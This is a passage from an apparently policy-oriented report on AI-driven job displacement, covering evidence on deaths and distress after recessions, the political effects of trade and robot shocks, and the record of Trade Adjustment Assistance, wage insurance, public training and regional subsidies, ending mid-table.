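For entrants, the closest evidence on deaths is a 2020 study by Schwandt and von Wachter of Americans who entered the labor market around the deep recession of the early 1980s. Starting in their late thirties, they died at higher rates than other cohorts, and the gap grew until they were 50. The extra deaths were from heart disease, lung cancer, liver disease and drug overdoses. They also earned less in middle age and were less likely to be married.

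Because of this long delay, today's death rates are a poor measure of the harm from the hiring gap. Panchal puts the combined death rate from drugs, alcohol and suicide among 18- to 25-year-olds at 27.2 per 100,000 in 2024, about the same as a decade earlier. If the early-1980s pattern repeated, the extra deaths among people who were 22 in 2024 would begin around 2040. People entering the job market now may avoid most of these deaths if they can find work in other fields.

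Measures of mental health change sooner, but they were already worsening before AI could have been responsible. *Rising Young Worker Despair in the United States* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2025) used surveys through 2023 and found that despair has increased among young workers but not among young students or homemakers. Brookings' *Monitoring well-being as a warning indicator* dates the decline in young people's mental health from 2011. An analyst who compared young people's mental health before and after ChatGPT's release would therefore blame AI for at least part of a trend that began a decade earlier.

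### Fear of losing a job

AI can also harm people who keep their jobs, if they expect to lose them. This fear could affect far more people than layoffs. If AI displaced a tenth of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, more than 33 million would still have jobs but would have reason to worry about losing them. To separate the effects of fear from those of job loss, researchers need to follow people who kept their jobs as well as people who lost them. So far, experienced workers in exposed occupations show no measurable job loss as a group, so a rise in distress among them would have to come mainly from fear, changes in the work itself or something unrelated to AI.

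Giuntella, König and Stella came close to this comparison in a 2025 study that used German surveys from 2000 to 2020. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI showed no clear decline in mental health or life satisfaction. But workers who said they worked more with AI were slightly less satisfied with their lives and jobs. Fear could explain this, or dissatisfied people may notice AI more. The surveys ended before ChatGPT, when few German office workers had reason to think a machine could do their whole job. The study is therefore weak evidence that today's workers are not worried.

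The evidence on deaths comes from people who lost their jobs or lived in areas where others did, so applying it to people who only fear losing their jobs would greatly overstate the number of deaths. Forecasts of sleep, anxiety and health care use should account for that fear, which may also affect how people vote before any layoffs happen.

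## Predicting the political reaction

In the United States and Western Europe, places that lost jobs to Chinese imports or industrial robots have mostly moved to the political right. The vote shifts were small, often a percentage point or two, but that can decide a close election. People who kept their jobs shifted as well, so a forecaster can't work out the political effect by counting displaced workers. AI threatens different people in different places than imports and robots did, and their political reaction is much harder to predict.

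### American elections during the China shock

Congressional districts rarely match commuting zones, so Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district. They gave each piece the import exposure of its commuting zone and weighted the piece by its share of the district's voting-age population. The table compares places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th.

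| Outcome | Years | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | 2002–10 | +11.8 |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it | 2002–16 | +13.2 |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–10 | −0.5 |
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–10 | +2.6 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–08 | +0.9 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–16 | +1.0 |
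| Fox News's share of cable news viewing | 2004–12 | +5.2 |

The change in the House vote is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates for presidential votes and conservative Republicans are significant only at the 10% level, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive.

Republicans could win more seats without winning more votes overall because of where they gained and lost votes. If their share rose from 49% to 51% in one district and fell from 70% to 68% in another of the same size, their total vote would be unchanged but they would gain a seat. The estimates suggest that Republicans gained vote share in competitive districts and lost it in safe ones, though none of the individual estimates is precise.

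The seats also took years to change hands. Chinese imports grew fastest after 2001, but exposed districts were no more likely than other districts to elect Republicans until 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, helped many new members win seats in Congress. The effect then lasted through 2016, and moderate Democrats had the largest losses.

The Republican gains in House seats came entirely from counties where most adults were non-Hispanic white. In the other counties, heavy exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points, almost all at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this way makes false positives more likely. But campaign donations also moved away from the center. Between 2002 and 2010, donations from left-wing donors grew about 35% more in exposed districts and those from right-wing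 donors 23% more, with no clear change among moderates.

A 2016 paper by Che and others, which Autor and colleagues cite, found the opposite effect on party votes. Counties more exposed to Chinese competition moved toward the Democrats in House elections, and apparently in presidential ones too. Autor and colleagues' own estimate for House votes is roughly in line with this. They attribute the disagreement over presidential votes partly to the period studied, since Che and others' data stopped in 2008 and included years when a sitting president was running.

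### Brexit, radical-right parties and robots

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union. Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, measured British regions' exposure to Chinese imports with the same kind of shift-share measure, using Chinese imports to the United States as the instrument. Leave's vote share was about 2 percentage points higher in regions one standard deviation more exposed. Like the estimates of local job losses, this one compares regions and gives no national total, though a national swing of 2 points would have reversed the result. Nicoli, in *Not so far east*, replicated the finding and concluded that imports from Central and Eastern Europe had a larger effect than Chinese imports.

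The pattern extends beyond one referendum. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) covered 76 parliamentary elections in 15 Western European countries. Regions hit harder by Chinese imports voted more for nationalist and radical-right parties, and their electorates moved to the right overall.

Robots seem to have had a similar political effect. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, could not simply use each voter's current job, because robots may already have changed it. A man who would once have been a welder may now drive a delivery van. They instead estimated each person's vulnerability from three things:

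- the jobs that someone like them would probably have held before robots spread
- how easily machines could do those jobs
- how fast the country was adopting robots

People who were more vulnerable gave more support to the radical right, even after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. The earlier working paper, *We Were the Robots* (2019), covers 14 countries from 1993 to 2016.

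Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political Machinery* that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in US local labor markets with more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election. Autor and colleagues calculated that she would also have won those states if the China shock had been half as large. Both claims can be true because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so almost any influence worth a point looks decisive. These calculations therefore reflect the narrow margins more than the importance of robots or imports.

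### Why people who kept their jobs change their votes

Political scientists distinguish pocketbook voting, in which people respond to their own finances, from sociotropic voting, in which they respond to how their country or community is doing. The European evidence mostly points to sociotropic voting. In the Brexit study, service workers, whose jobs Chinese goods did not threaten directly, reacted about as strongly as everyone else. Retired people were the main exception. Colantone and Stanig likewise found in *Globalisation and economic nationalism* that people in hard-hit regions across Western Europe voted alike whether or not they worked in the affected industries.

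A waiter in a furniture town has reasons to react politically even if his own job is safe, because the restaurant has fewer customers and the council has less money. Autor and colleagues suggest that as more people claim benefits and tax revenue falls, groups compete harder for public money and support the politicians who seem to be on their side. Another explanation is that hardship strengthens people's attachment to a group, such as the white working class. Politicians may encourage this by campaigning on divisive issues that motivate their core supporters to vote. Autor and colleagues can't separate these explanations with their data, and all of them may apply.

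Attachment to a group can also change what people ask of government. Autor and colleagues describe a model by Gennaioli and Tabellini in which voters can see politics as a conflict between classes, where taxes and benefits matter most, or between nationalists and cosmopolitans. If globalization makes the cultural conflict more important, people who lose from globalization demand more protection from imports and less redistribution. This would explain why some workers who lost out moved to parties that favor free markets at home.

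In surveys of individuals, Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots saw economic conditions as worse, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt they had less influence on politics. These attitudes could help any opposition party. Stanig, quoted in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, suspects that the reaction favored the right partly because labor unions had declined. In a later paper, Anelli and co-authors found that robots reduced union membership in 15 European countries by moving employment out of unionized industries. This supports part of Stanig's explanation, but it does not show that stronger unions would have changed the votes.

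### Lost status or lost income

Mutz, a political scientist, argues that the economic explanation of Trump's victory is mostly wrong. Her study, *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), uses a survey of the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016 to test whether people whose finances worsened moved toward the Republican candidate. She looked at changes in family income, in whether people were looking for work, and in how they thought their family was doing. She also matched each person to data on unemployment, manufacturing jobs and median income in their zip code.

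The shift to Trump was related to people's views on trade and China, which were closer to his than to those of Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012. Mutz interprets these views as signs of status threat, a fear among white people, Christians and men that their group, or the United States itself, is losing its dominant position. Changes in people's finances had little effect on their votes. She adds that the timing doesn't fit economic hardship as an explanation, since unemployment was falling in 2016 and manufacturing employment had risen slightly since 2010.

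The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed her data. His main objection, in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), is that Mutz counted opposition to trade agreements and the belief that China threatens American jobs as signs of status threat. Trump had presented both issues as matters of working-class jobs, so Morgan counted them as economic interests. The table, based on a separate 2016 survey from Mutz's study, shows how much more likely white voters without a bachelor's degree were than those with one to prefer Trump to Clinton.

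| Characteristics and views held constant | Remaining gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Sex, age, religiosity and income | 24.2 |
| The same, plus economic interests as Morgan defines them | 7.3 |
| The same, plus economic interests and views on immigration and foreign policy | 1.0 |
| The same as the first row, plus status threat as Morgan defines it | 0.6 |

Economic interests and status threat each account for most of the gap, and the last two figures are too close to tell apart. Morgan concludes that the contest "is probably a tie", though he accepts that status threat explains somewhat more than economic interests alone.

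In her *Response to Morgan* (2018), Mutz defends her classification with earlier research on trade, which found that people's industry and skills predict their opinions of trade poorly. Their beliefs about how trade affects the whole country and their attitudes to other racial groups and to foreigners are better predictors. This is a good argument against treating opposition to trade as self-interest but a weaker one against an economic cause, because someone who opposes trade after the local factory closes may be worried about the town's economy and not about personal income. Fiorina (2024) uses the exchange as an example of how researchers can read the same variable as cultural or as economic.

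Mutz's panel also tests changes within only one election cycle, so it can't detect the effect of a long decline, as *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025) points out. A family whose income fell in 2003 and never recovered would show no new hardship between 2012 and 2016. Similarly, Morgan doubts that a zip code's recent share of factory jobs can capture how residents see decades of industrial decline.

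Mutz fairly objects that studies comparing places can mislead researchers about individuals. The robot study partly answers this objection because it used individual votes and adjusted for status threat. Economic loss and status threat can also be parts of one process. *Voices from the margins* reviews research in which economic decline lowers the social standing of manual workers, and their anxiety about status then draws them to the radical right. If that is right, adjusting for status anxiety removes part of the economic effect.

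Forecasters may not need to settle this dispute. Mutz's results suggest that a worker's own pay cut is a poor guide to that worker's vote, and the trade studies suggest that a town's decline is a better one. A forecaster should therefore start with places that are likely to decline visibly and groups whose standing depends on their jobs. These groups could include accountants, programmers and other professionals, who until recently had little reason to fear losing status to a machine.

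### Why AI may not push voters to the nationalist right

The rightward shift after the China shock came mainly from white voters in places that had lost factory jobs. Workers exposed to AI are more often women, graduates and city dwellers, and the United States has few recent cases of such people losing work on a large scale. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had an unusual political effect because its damage was geographically concentrated, whereas new technology has affected both rich cities and factory towns. AI exposure is spread still more evenly, which suggests a weaker reaction in most places.

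The effect of any political reaction will also depend on where the losses fall. Massachusetts and Washington, DC, which top Digital Planet's ranking, both vote heavily Democratic. Angry voters there could change the kind of Democrat who wins without changing the winning party. Small shifts matter more in close states. Suppose the most exposed cities cast a quarter of a state's votes, and 2% of the votes in those cities switch from one party to the other. Each party's statewide share changes by half a percentage point, so the margin changes by a full point, more than Trump's margin in Michigan, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin in 2016. Raleigh and Madison, both on Digital Planet's list of high-risk places, are in closely contested states.

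AI also differs from import competition in whom voters can blame. Voters could blame China for imports, but the best-known AI companies are American, so anger might turn toward technology firms and their owners, and the conflict might look more like one between classes. Colantone, in a news item from Bocconi University, notes that firms that adopt robots tend to do well, so there are gains to share. Workers who see those gains may demand a share.

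But people do not always blame the cause of their losses. In Britain, hostility to immigration was strongly linked to voting Leave. It was higher in regions hit by Chinese imports, but had no clear link to the number of immigrants in a region. The published version of the study, Colantone and Stanig (2018), does find more Leave votes where more people had come from the countries that joined the EU later, so immigration itself had some effect. The radical right also gained from the spread of robots, which are neither foreign workers nor imports. If AI makes it harder for graduates to find work, politicians could blame foreign students or skilled migrants as easily as technology companies.

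*No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019) found a weaker reaction than these examples might suggest. In the experiment, information about machines replacing jobs convinced American workers that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and reading about a threat is much milder than seeing colleagues laid off, but the result suggests that warnings alone are unlikely to start a political movement.

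This evidence does not point to a single political direction. The loss of moderate politicians is probably the China shock finding that would carry over best to AI, since it occurred in both white and non-white areas, while the direction of the political shift differed between them. Higher turnout is also plausible. Forecasting that AI will help the nationalist right in particular requires a further argument about whom voters will blame and which party will speak for them.

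### Worries about AI and changed votes

Polls about AI and jobs measure attitudes, which can be widespread without affecting an election. Trade in 2016 is a useful precedent. In Mutz's panel, Americans' opinions on trade and immigration changed only slightly between 2012 and 2016. But voters saw little difference between Obama and Romney on trade agreements in 2012, and a wide one between Clinton and Trump in 2016. Opinions that had hardly mattered in 2012 helped decide the 2016 election because a candidate had moved toward them.

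A poll showing that most people fear AI will destroy jobs is little help in predicting votes if both parties take similar positions on the issue. A breakdown by sex, age or party can show who might respond if one party changed its position. To find out whether anyone did respond, researchers need to survey the same people before and after the change and check official records to see who voted. Asking people how they voted four years earlier is unreliable, because some forget and others claim to have backed the winner. Mutz makes this criticism of an earlier study by Morgan and Lee, in which about 28% of Trump's voters said they had supported Obama or stayed home in 2012, a figure she considers improbably high.

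Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of anger about jobs. Residents may object to the noise, land use or effect on electricity prices, and they may live far from the offices where AI is replacing workers. A candidate who campaigns against a data center could win votes from people who aren't worried about their jobs.

The congressional elections of November 2026 could provide a rough first test. Analysts could score districts by AI exposure and see whether votes shifted more where exposure was higher. They would have to control for each district's education levels and past voting, because exposed places have more graduates, and graduates' party loyalties were already changing before ChatGPT. Midterm elections also often go against the president's party, whatever the job market is like.

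New district boundaries are a further problem, since Texas, California and other states redrew theirs before the 2026 vote. Between 2002 and 2016, 15.7% of redrawn districts changed party at the next election, compared with 3.8% of other districts. Autor and colleagues left out any two-year period in which a district's boundaries changed. Doing the same for 2026 would remove some of the country's largest states.

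Finding no effect in 2026 would not rule out a later one. The job losses so far have mostly been among people in their early twenties, who vote less than older people, and the China shock took most of a decade to change who won House seats. The 2028 presidential election should be a better test, because every county will choose among the same candidates and county boundaries rarely change. By then more voters may also have seen AI affect jobs in their own town.

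## Choosing help for workers who lose their jobs

Governments usually help displaced workers by extending their unemployment benefits and paying for training. The United States has also tried wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The best evidence on both approaches comes from a program for people who lost work to imports. Early evaluations suggested that the program had failed, but later ones have been much more favorable.

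### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) ran from 1962 to 2022. It paid for up to three years of training and extended workers' unemployment benefits, generally only if they trained. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) puts the median cost per person at $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year for the extra benefits.

Before workers could sign up, a group of at least three of them, or their employer, union or state career center, had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether imports or moving work abroad had caused the job losses. Approval covered everyone laid off from the plant over about three years.

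The government's own evaluation was discouraging. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared participants in 26 states with similar laid-off factory workers from the same areas. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Yet they still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year, and about $37,000 less over all four years. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, cited the evaluation in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urged Congress to let the program expire.

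Schochet and colleagues were more cautious, noting that many trainees looked for work at the worst point of a recession, after most of the comparison group had already gone back to work. People may also have turned to TAA because they had already failed to find a job. More than 80% of participants had used up their ordinary unemployment benefits, compared with about 45% of the comparison group. Among people who had used up their benefits, TAA raised employment by the end of the four years and had no effect on earnings. That result probably overstates how well the program worked, since the offer of training gives people a reason to stay on benefits.

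Hyman found a way around the problem. The Department of Labor assigned petitions mainly by how busy each investigator was, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore get different decisions largely by luck. Suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones 50%, and workers whose cases go to the lenient ones later earn $3,000 a year more on average. Only 30 workers in every 100 owe their approval to the choice of investigator, so the whole difference must come from them:

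Effect of approval = $3,000 ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = $10,000 a year

Hyman matched petitions to the earnings records of about 300,000 workers. A direct comparison suggested that approved workers earned $964 a year less than rejected ones. A comparison based on which investigator handled each petition suggested that approval raised earnings by $10,256 a year between the second and tenth years. Approved workers had probably come from the industries with the worst prospects, which made the program look harmful in the direct comparison.

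Workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained and were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay. Multiplying $10,256 a year by nine years would give about $92,000, but that calculation treats gaps in the earnings records differently, and $50,000 is the safer figure for a forecast.

Hyman's result describes borderline cases, in which investigators could reasonably disagree, so it applies less to plants that imports had plainly ruined. It is still much stronger evidence than the 2012 comparison, because chance mostly determined which workers were in each group in Hyman's study.

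### Why the gains faded and few workers enrolled

The yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year, but it did not fade in states where training lasted longer than the national median. Hyman concludes that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date, though the states with longer training may have differed in other ways. Between 2001 and 2007, the jobs that trainees most often aimed for included office clerk, computer operator and transcribing-machine operator. Many workers from the men's clothing industry trained as sewing machine operators, which kept them in an industry that was moving abroad.

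The gains from training were nearly twice as large in places with high unemployment as elsewhere. Workers in these places who were approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) were about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 50 points more likely to change industry. Most people stayed put during the China shock, so this suggests some of them would have left with the right help. TAA would also cover 90% of moving costs, but these payments made up less than 0.1% of its spending.

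Hyman estimates the return to society at between 0% and 9.1% a year, depending on how much the necessary taxes harm the economy.

Only about half of eligible workers used a significant Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) service, and the share ranged from under 30% in some states to over 80% in others. Many more workers never became eligible, because nobody petitioned for them or because the rules excluded them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* describes a period after 2013 when only production workers qualified, not service workers. In 2021 the program spent $441 million on 21,286 people.

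This problem would be worse in a version of TAA for AI. Customs records show when imports rise, but no public record shows when a firm hands a clerk's tasks to software. Investigators would have to rely heavily on employers' explanations, which are unreliable.

### Wage insurance

Long training makes little sense for someone close to retirement. TAA therefore gave workers aged 50 and over an alternative:

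Yearly payment = 50% × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000, and workers whose new jobs paid more than $50,000 did not qualify. The payment makes any offer below the old wage worth more, so people are more willing to accept low offers and have a reason to search harder.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested wage insurance using its minimum age of 50 and records on 76,500 workers. People laid off just after turning 50 should be much like those laid off just before, except that only the older group could get the payment. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which might draw some people out of work. To remove that effect, they subtracted any change at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

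Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the fourth. Over four years, workers just under the age limit earned $68,630. Eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, or about 26%, not counting the payments themselves. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner.

These gains are relative to a comparison group that could still get TAA's training and extended benefits, not to workers with no help. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may lead to similar long-run employment and earnings. Wage insurance is far cheaper than training. The average recipient collected about $5,600, and higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the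 government's payments.

Wage insurance did not move workers into growing industries or better jobs. Eligible workers changed industries no more often than ineligible workers, and their new employers were no better. A similar program for people who lose jobs to AI could therefore pay clerical workers to move into jobs just as exposed to AI as their old ones.

Other versions have done badly because of their eligibility rules. A Canadian experiment covered 75% of the pay gap, but only for people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and most of those who missed out could not find a suitable job in time. A German scheme required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few did. TAA's pilot version also had a 26-week deadline and attracted few people.

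The strongest evidence comes from people aged about 50 in a program too small to give employers a reason to react. If millions of workers qualified, employers might offer lower wages, and some recipients would take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled. The payment limits would also exclude many professionals. A secretary whose pay fell from $44,000 to $36,000 would receive $8,000 over two years, half of what she lost over that time. A financial analyst whose pay fell from $100,000 to $50,000 would receive $10,000, a tenth of the loss, and one whose new job paid $51,000 would get nothing.

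### Ordinary public training

Since 2014, most federal help has come through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which is open to people who lose work for any reason. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million periods of participation from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% included formal training. Most people got lighter help, such as career advice and job matching. Among those with adequate records, 45% returned to their previous industry and 27% to their previous occupation.

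The training is cheap, at roughly $2,500 per person. About 200,000 people a year receive vouchers, at a total cost of around $500 million. They choose among more than 75,000 courses without information that would let them compare how earlier students did.

More than three-quarters of trainees earned more after training. But people often enroll just after their pay has fallen, and it would have partly recovered anyway. The data also leave out people who never found work, so the true results are worse. Randomized trials of public training found no significant gains in employment or earnings. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the system gives vulnerable workers a floor but doesn't move them out of jobs at risk of automation. Apprenticeships had the best results, but they made up only 2% of training in 2023–24, and the people who get them may be unusually capable or motivated.

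### Sectoral training

Sectoral training prepares people for specific jobs in one industry and is run in cooperation with employers there. It has the strongest evidence of any kind of training because several programs have assigned places by lottery. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed these trials and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training and that the gains lasted.

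The successful programs screen applicants. They teach job skills and workplace habits such as punctuality and communication, and they help with practical problems that might make someone drop out. Katz and colleagues trace the earnings gains mostly to people getting into better-paying industries, since employment rose too little to explain them. Trainees leave with certificates that any employer in the industry recognizes. Firms have little reason to pay for such training, because a competitor can hire the worker away.

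Each of these features makes the programs hard to expand. The lottery includes only people who passed the screening, so the 12% to 34% range does not apply to everyone who might enroll. A program also needs employers who are hiring. If it trains 100 people for a hospital chain with 100 vacancies, they may all find work, but if it trains 1,000 for the same vacancies, most of them will not get those jobs. Staff who know the local employers are also scarce. A government could multiply WIOA vouchers in a year, but it would probably need much longer to build hundreds of good sectoral programs.

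The trials also enrolled low-wage workers, and few of them resemble a displaced accountant.

### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matches each person who took WIOA training from 2012 to 2024 with a similar person who received only job-search help. For people from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–24. The researchers attribute the larger gain mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to courses that teach people to work with AI.

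In the August 2025 version of the paper by Hyman and colleagues, trainees from exposed occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter on average, but those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained $1,039, or 29% less.

These gains look too large. An extra $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, about 27% of the $44,000 that trainees from exposed jobs earned beforehand. That is close to the gains from the best sectoral programs, yet randomized trials of this training system found no significant effect. The matching may have missed some differences between trainees and the comparison group, such as ambition. Firms were also very short of staff in those years and may have hired trainees whom they would reject in a weaker market. The researchers followed people for only three quarters after training, which is too short to show whether the gains last. TAA's gains faded over ten years.

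Karen Ni, one of the study's authors, cautions in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) that the results come mostly from lower-income workers and should not be taken as advice for everyone to retrain.

The study also split occupations into high and low exposure using a score that predates chatbots, a 2018 rating of how well machine learning suited each job. The researchers call an occupation "AI retrainable" if people leaving it typically moved to more exposed work that paid more, and they put 25% to 40% of occupations in this category. Paralegals did especially well. But a paralegal who moved in 2019 to a better-paid job with a higher exposure score may now be at greater risk of losing their job than before, so the findings don't show which moves are safe now.

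Retraining for office work has long had poor results. Of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) trainees who took courses in office and administrative support, only about a third were working in that field at the end of the 2012 evaluation, compared with more than half of those who trained for production, transportation or skilled health care jobs. AI can now do much of what those office courses taught. A public program that sends a displaced bookkeeper on a data entry course would probably be training her for another job she would lose.

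Less exposed jobs have drawbacks too. Truck driving is the most common job among people leaving WIOA training, at 16%. In 2016 the White House's economists expected 1.3 million truck drivers to face competition from self-driving vehicles by 2026. Nursing is a safer choice, but only about 5% of trainees become registered nurses. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. A secretary who trains as a nursing assistant would be better protected from AI but might take a large pay cut, so she might need both training and wage insurance.

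### People who have never been hired

Neither TAA nor wage insurance can help entrants, who have no layoff or previous wage to base a claim on. WIOA has a program for young people, but it concentrates on those who face serious obstacles to work, and most unemployed graduates would not qualify.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Year Up, which combines about six months of classes with a six-month internship for low-income young adults. Social Programs That Work, a website that reviews randomized trials, reports that a trial in several cities found major earnings gains that lasted seven years. Year Up has specialized in fields such as information technology and financial operations, where AI may since have taken over some entry-level work. Combining classes with an internship may still work in other fields, because an internship gives beginners the practical experience that employers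 of young people increasingly seem to want and lets employers see what they can do.

Apprenticeships offer the same advantage and would suit graduates as well as people without degrees. Paying part of a beginner's wage during training would probably be a better use of public money than funding another classroom course, because the payroll data suggest that AI competes most with the knowledge taught in classrooms. Nobody has tested this on graduates shut out of exposed occupations. Employers might also take the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway.

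### Plans for workers displaced by AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the Labor Department to use discretionary funds to rapidly retrain people who lose jobs to AI, and to help states determine who is eligible. That month, Congress extended Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, to courses of 8 to 15 weeks, starting in July 2026. Eligibility does not depend on why a person needs training, so both people entering the workforce and displaced clerks can use the grants.

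Both plans favor speed, which is a concern because Hyman's TAA results showed lasting gains only where training was longer. Unlike WIOA vouchers, the new grants require a course to show that at least 70% of its students finish and at least 70% find work. A course could still meet that standard by preparing people for jobs that AI will change two years later.

The Century Foundation, a progressive US think tank, has proposed replacing TAA with a universal program covering permanent job losses from trade, technology and changes in government policy. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations and use it, along with information about the particular layoff, to decide who had lost work to automation. Workers would not have to prove exactly what software their employer had bought. However, the list would have to rely on something like the exposure scores, which can differ for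 the same occupation, and workers whose occupations narrowly missed the list would get nothing.

Singapore has avoided this difficulty by not requiring that AI be the reason for a layoff. In April 2025 it began paying up to S$6,000 over six months to lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs involuntarily and take part in job search activities. A program like this costs more because it includes people whom AI never affected, but the extra cost seems reasonable for reaching people quickly, given how many eligible workers TAA missed.

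### Matching the remedy to the group

The choice depends mostly on whether the person has lost a job, how many working years remain and whether similar jobs are disappearing too.

| Group | Best-supported help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers in their fifties and sixties | Wage insurance | The next job may be just as exposed |
| Younger clerical workers | Longer training for a less exposed occupation, with income support | Few finish quickly, and the new job may pay less |
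| Low-wage workers without degrees | Sectoral training | Limited places and screening |
| Mid-career professionals | Job search help and wage insurance with higher limits | Nobody has tested it at these incomes |
| Entrants | Paid apprenticeships and internships | Depends on employers creating places |

The costs differ widely. In the earlier illustration, AI displaces 610,000 mostly clerical workers, and about 197,000 of them find new jobs that pay less. Wage insurance would cost about $1.1 billion if it covered all ages and cost the same $5,600 per person as before. TAA spent an average of about $27,000 per participant between 2009 and 2022, so giving all 610,000 workers the full program would cost about $16 billion, or $8 billion if half enrolled. WIOA vouchers for all 610,000 would cost about $1.5 billion.

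A government short of money should therefore start with wage insurance, which can begin as soon as someone finds work, and reserve long training for people with enough working years left to benefit. It can also give the same person both. A 45-year-old clerk could train for a year and then collect wage insurance in a new occupation. TAA mostly prevented this combination by limiting wage insurance to older workers.

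Every remedy in the table gets people into jobs that already exist, and there may be few such jobs where a large office has just closed. Some workers could move, as TAA trainees in high-unemployment areas did, but those who stay will need more jobs to open nearby.

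## Choosing help for places and households

Training and wage insurance are meant to restore a worker's own earnings, so they do little for a diner owner whose customers have lost their jobs, or for the children of a parent who never finds work. Governments have tried to limit this wider damage by subsidizing regions, paying families and raising tariffs. These policies have created jobs, improved health or won votes, but have seldom done all three.

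### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation created in 1933, was one of the largest US attempts to transform a poor region. It built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal across 163 mostly rural counties and sold cheap electricity to attract factories. In the early 1950s the federal subsidy was worth about 10% of a typical household's income. By 1960 it was negligible, so economists can check whether the gains outlasted the subsidy.

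*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares Tennessee Valley Authority counties with similar counties in six regions where Congress considered creating such authorities but never did. Farm employment grew while the subsidies lasted, then lost all its gains. In 2000, forty years after the subsidies ended, manufacturing employment was still growing faster than in the comparison counties, likely because factories become more productive near other factories, where they can share skilled workers and knowledge.

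Kline and Moretti estimate that this advantage did not make the country richer, because other regions lost as much from having fewer factories nearby as the Tennessee Valley gained from having more. The dams and roads did raise national productivity, enough to give the program benefits of $23.8 billion against costs of $17.3 billion. These national figures depend on a model, since nobody can observe the United States without the TVA. Kline and Moretti also warn that the result probably depends on conditions in the 1930s, and a town that loses an insurance office today already has electricity and roads.

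### What a local job costs

State and local governments now mostly try to create jobs by offering companies tax breaks and cash. Bartik (2020), in *Bringing Jobs to People*, estimates that a typical package costs $196,000 for each job it creates, because most of the money goes to companies that would have come anyway. A package worth 2% of a firm's wages changes about one location decision in ten, so the government pays ten firms to gain one:

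Cost of the jobs gained = 2% of wages ÷ 0.10 = 20% of wages, for as long as the payments last

Financial incentives can matter little in a company's choice of location. Amazon chose northern Virginia for its second headquarters with an offer of almost $800 million, although Maryland had offered more than $3 billion for a site in the same metropolitan area.

Services to businesses are much cheaper, at about $34,000 per job. They include technical advice for small manufacturers and community college courses designed for one employer. Bartik derives this figure from how much the services raise firms' productivity, not from a count of jobs, so it is less certain than it looks.

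A new job may not go to a local person who needs one. On average, eight in ten new jobs eventually go to people who move into the area, and two go to residents who would otherwise be out of work. In distressed areas it is about three in ten. Dividing the cost of a job by these shares gives the cost of getting one more resident into work:

| Policy | Cost per job | Per extra resident in work, average area | Per extra resident in work, distressed area |
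|---|---|---|---|
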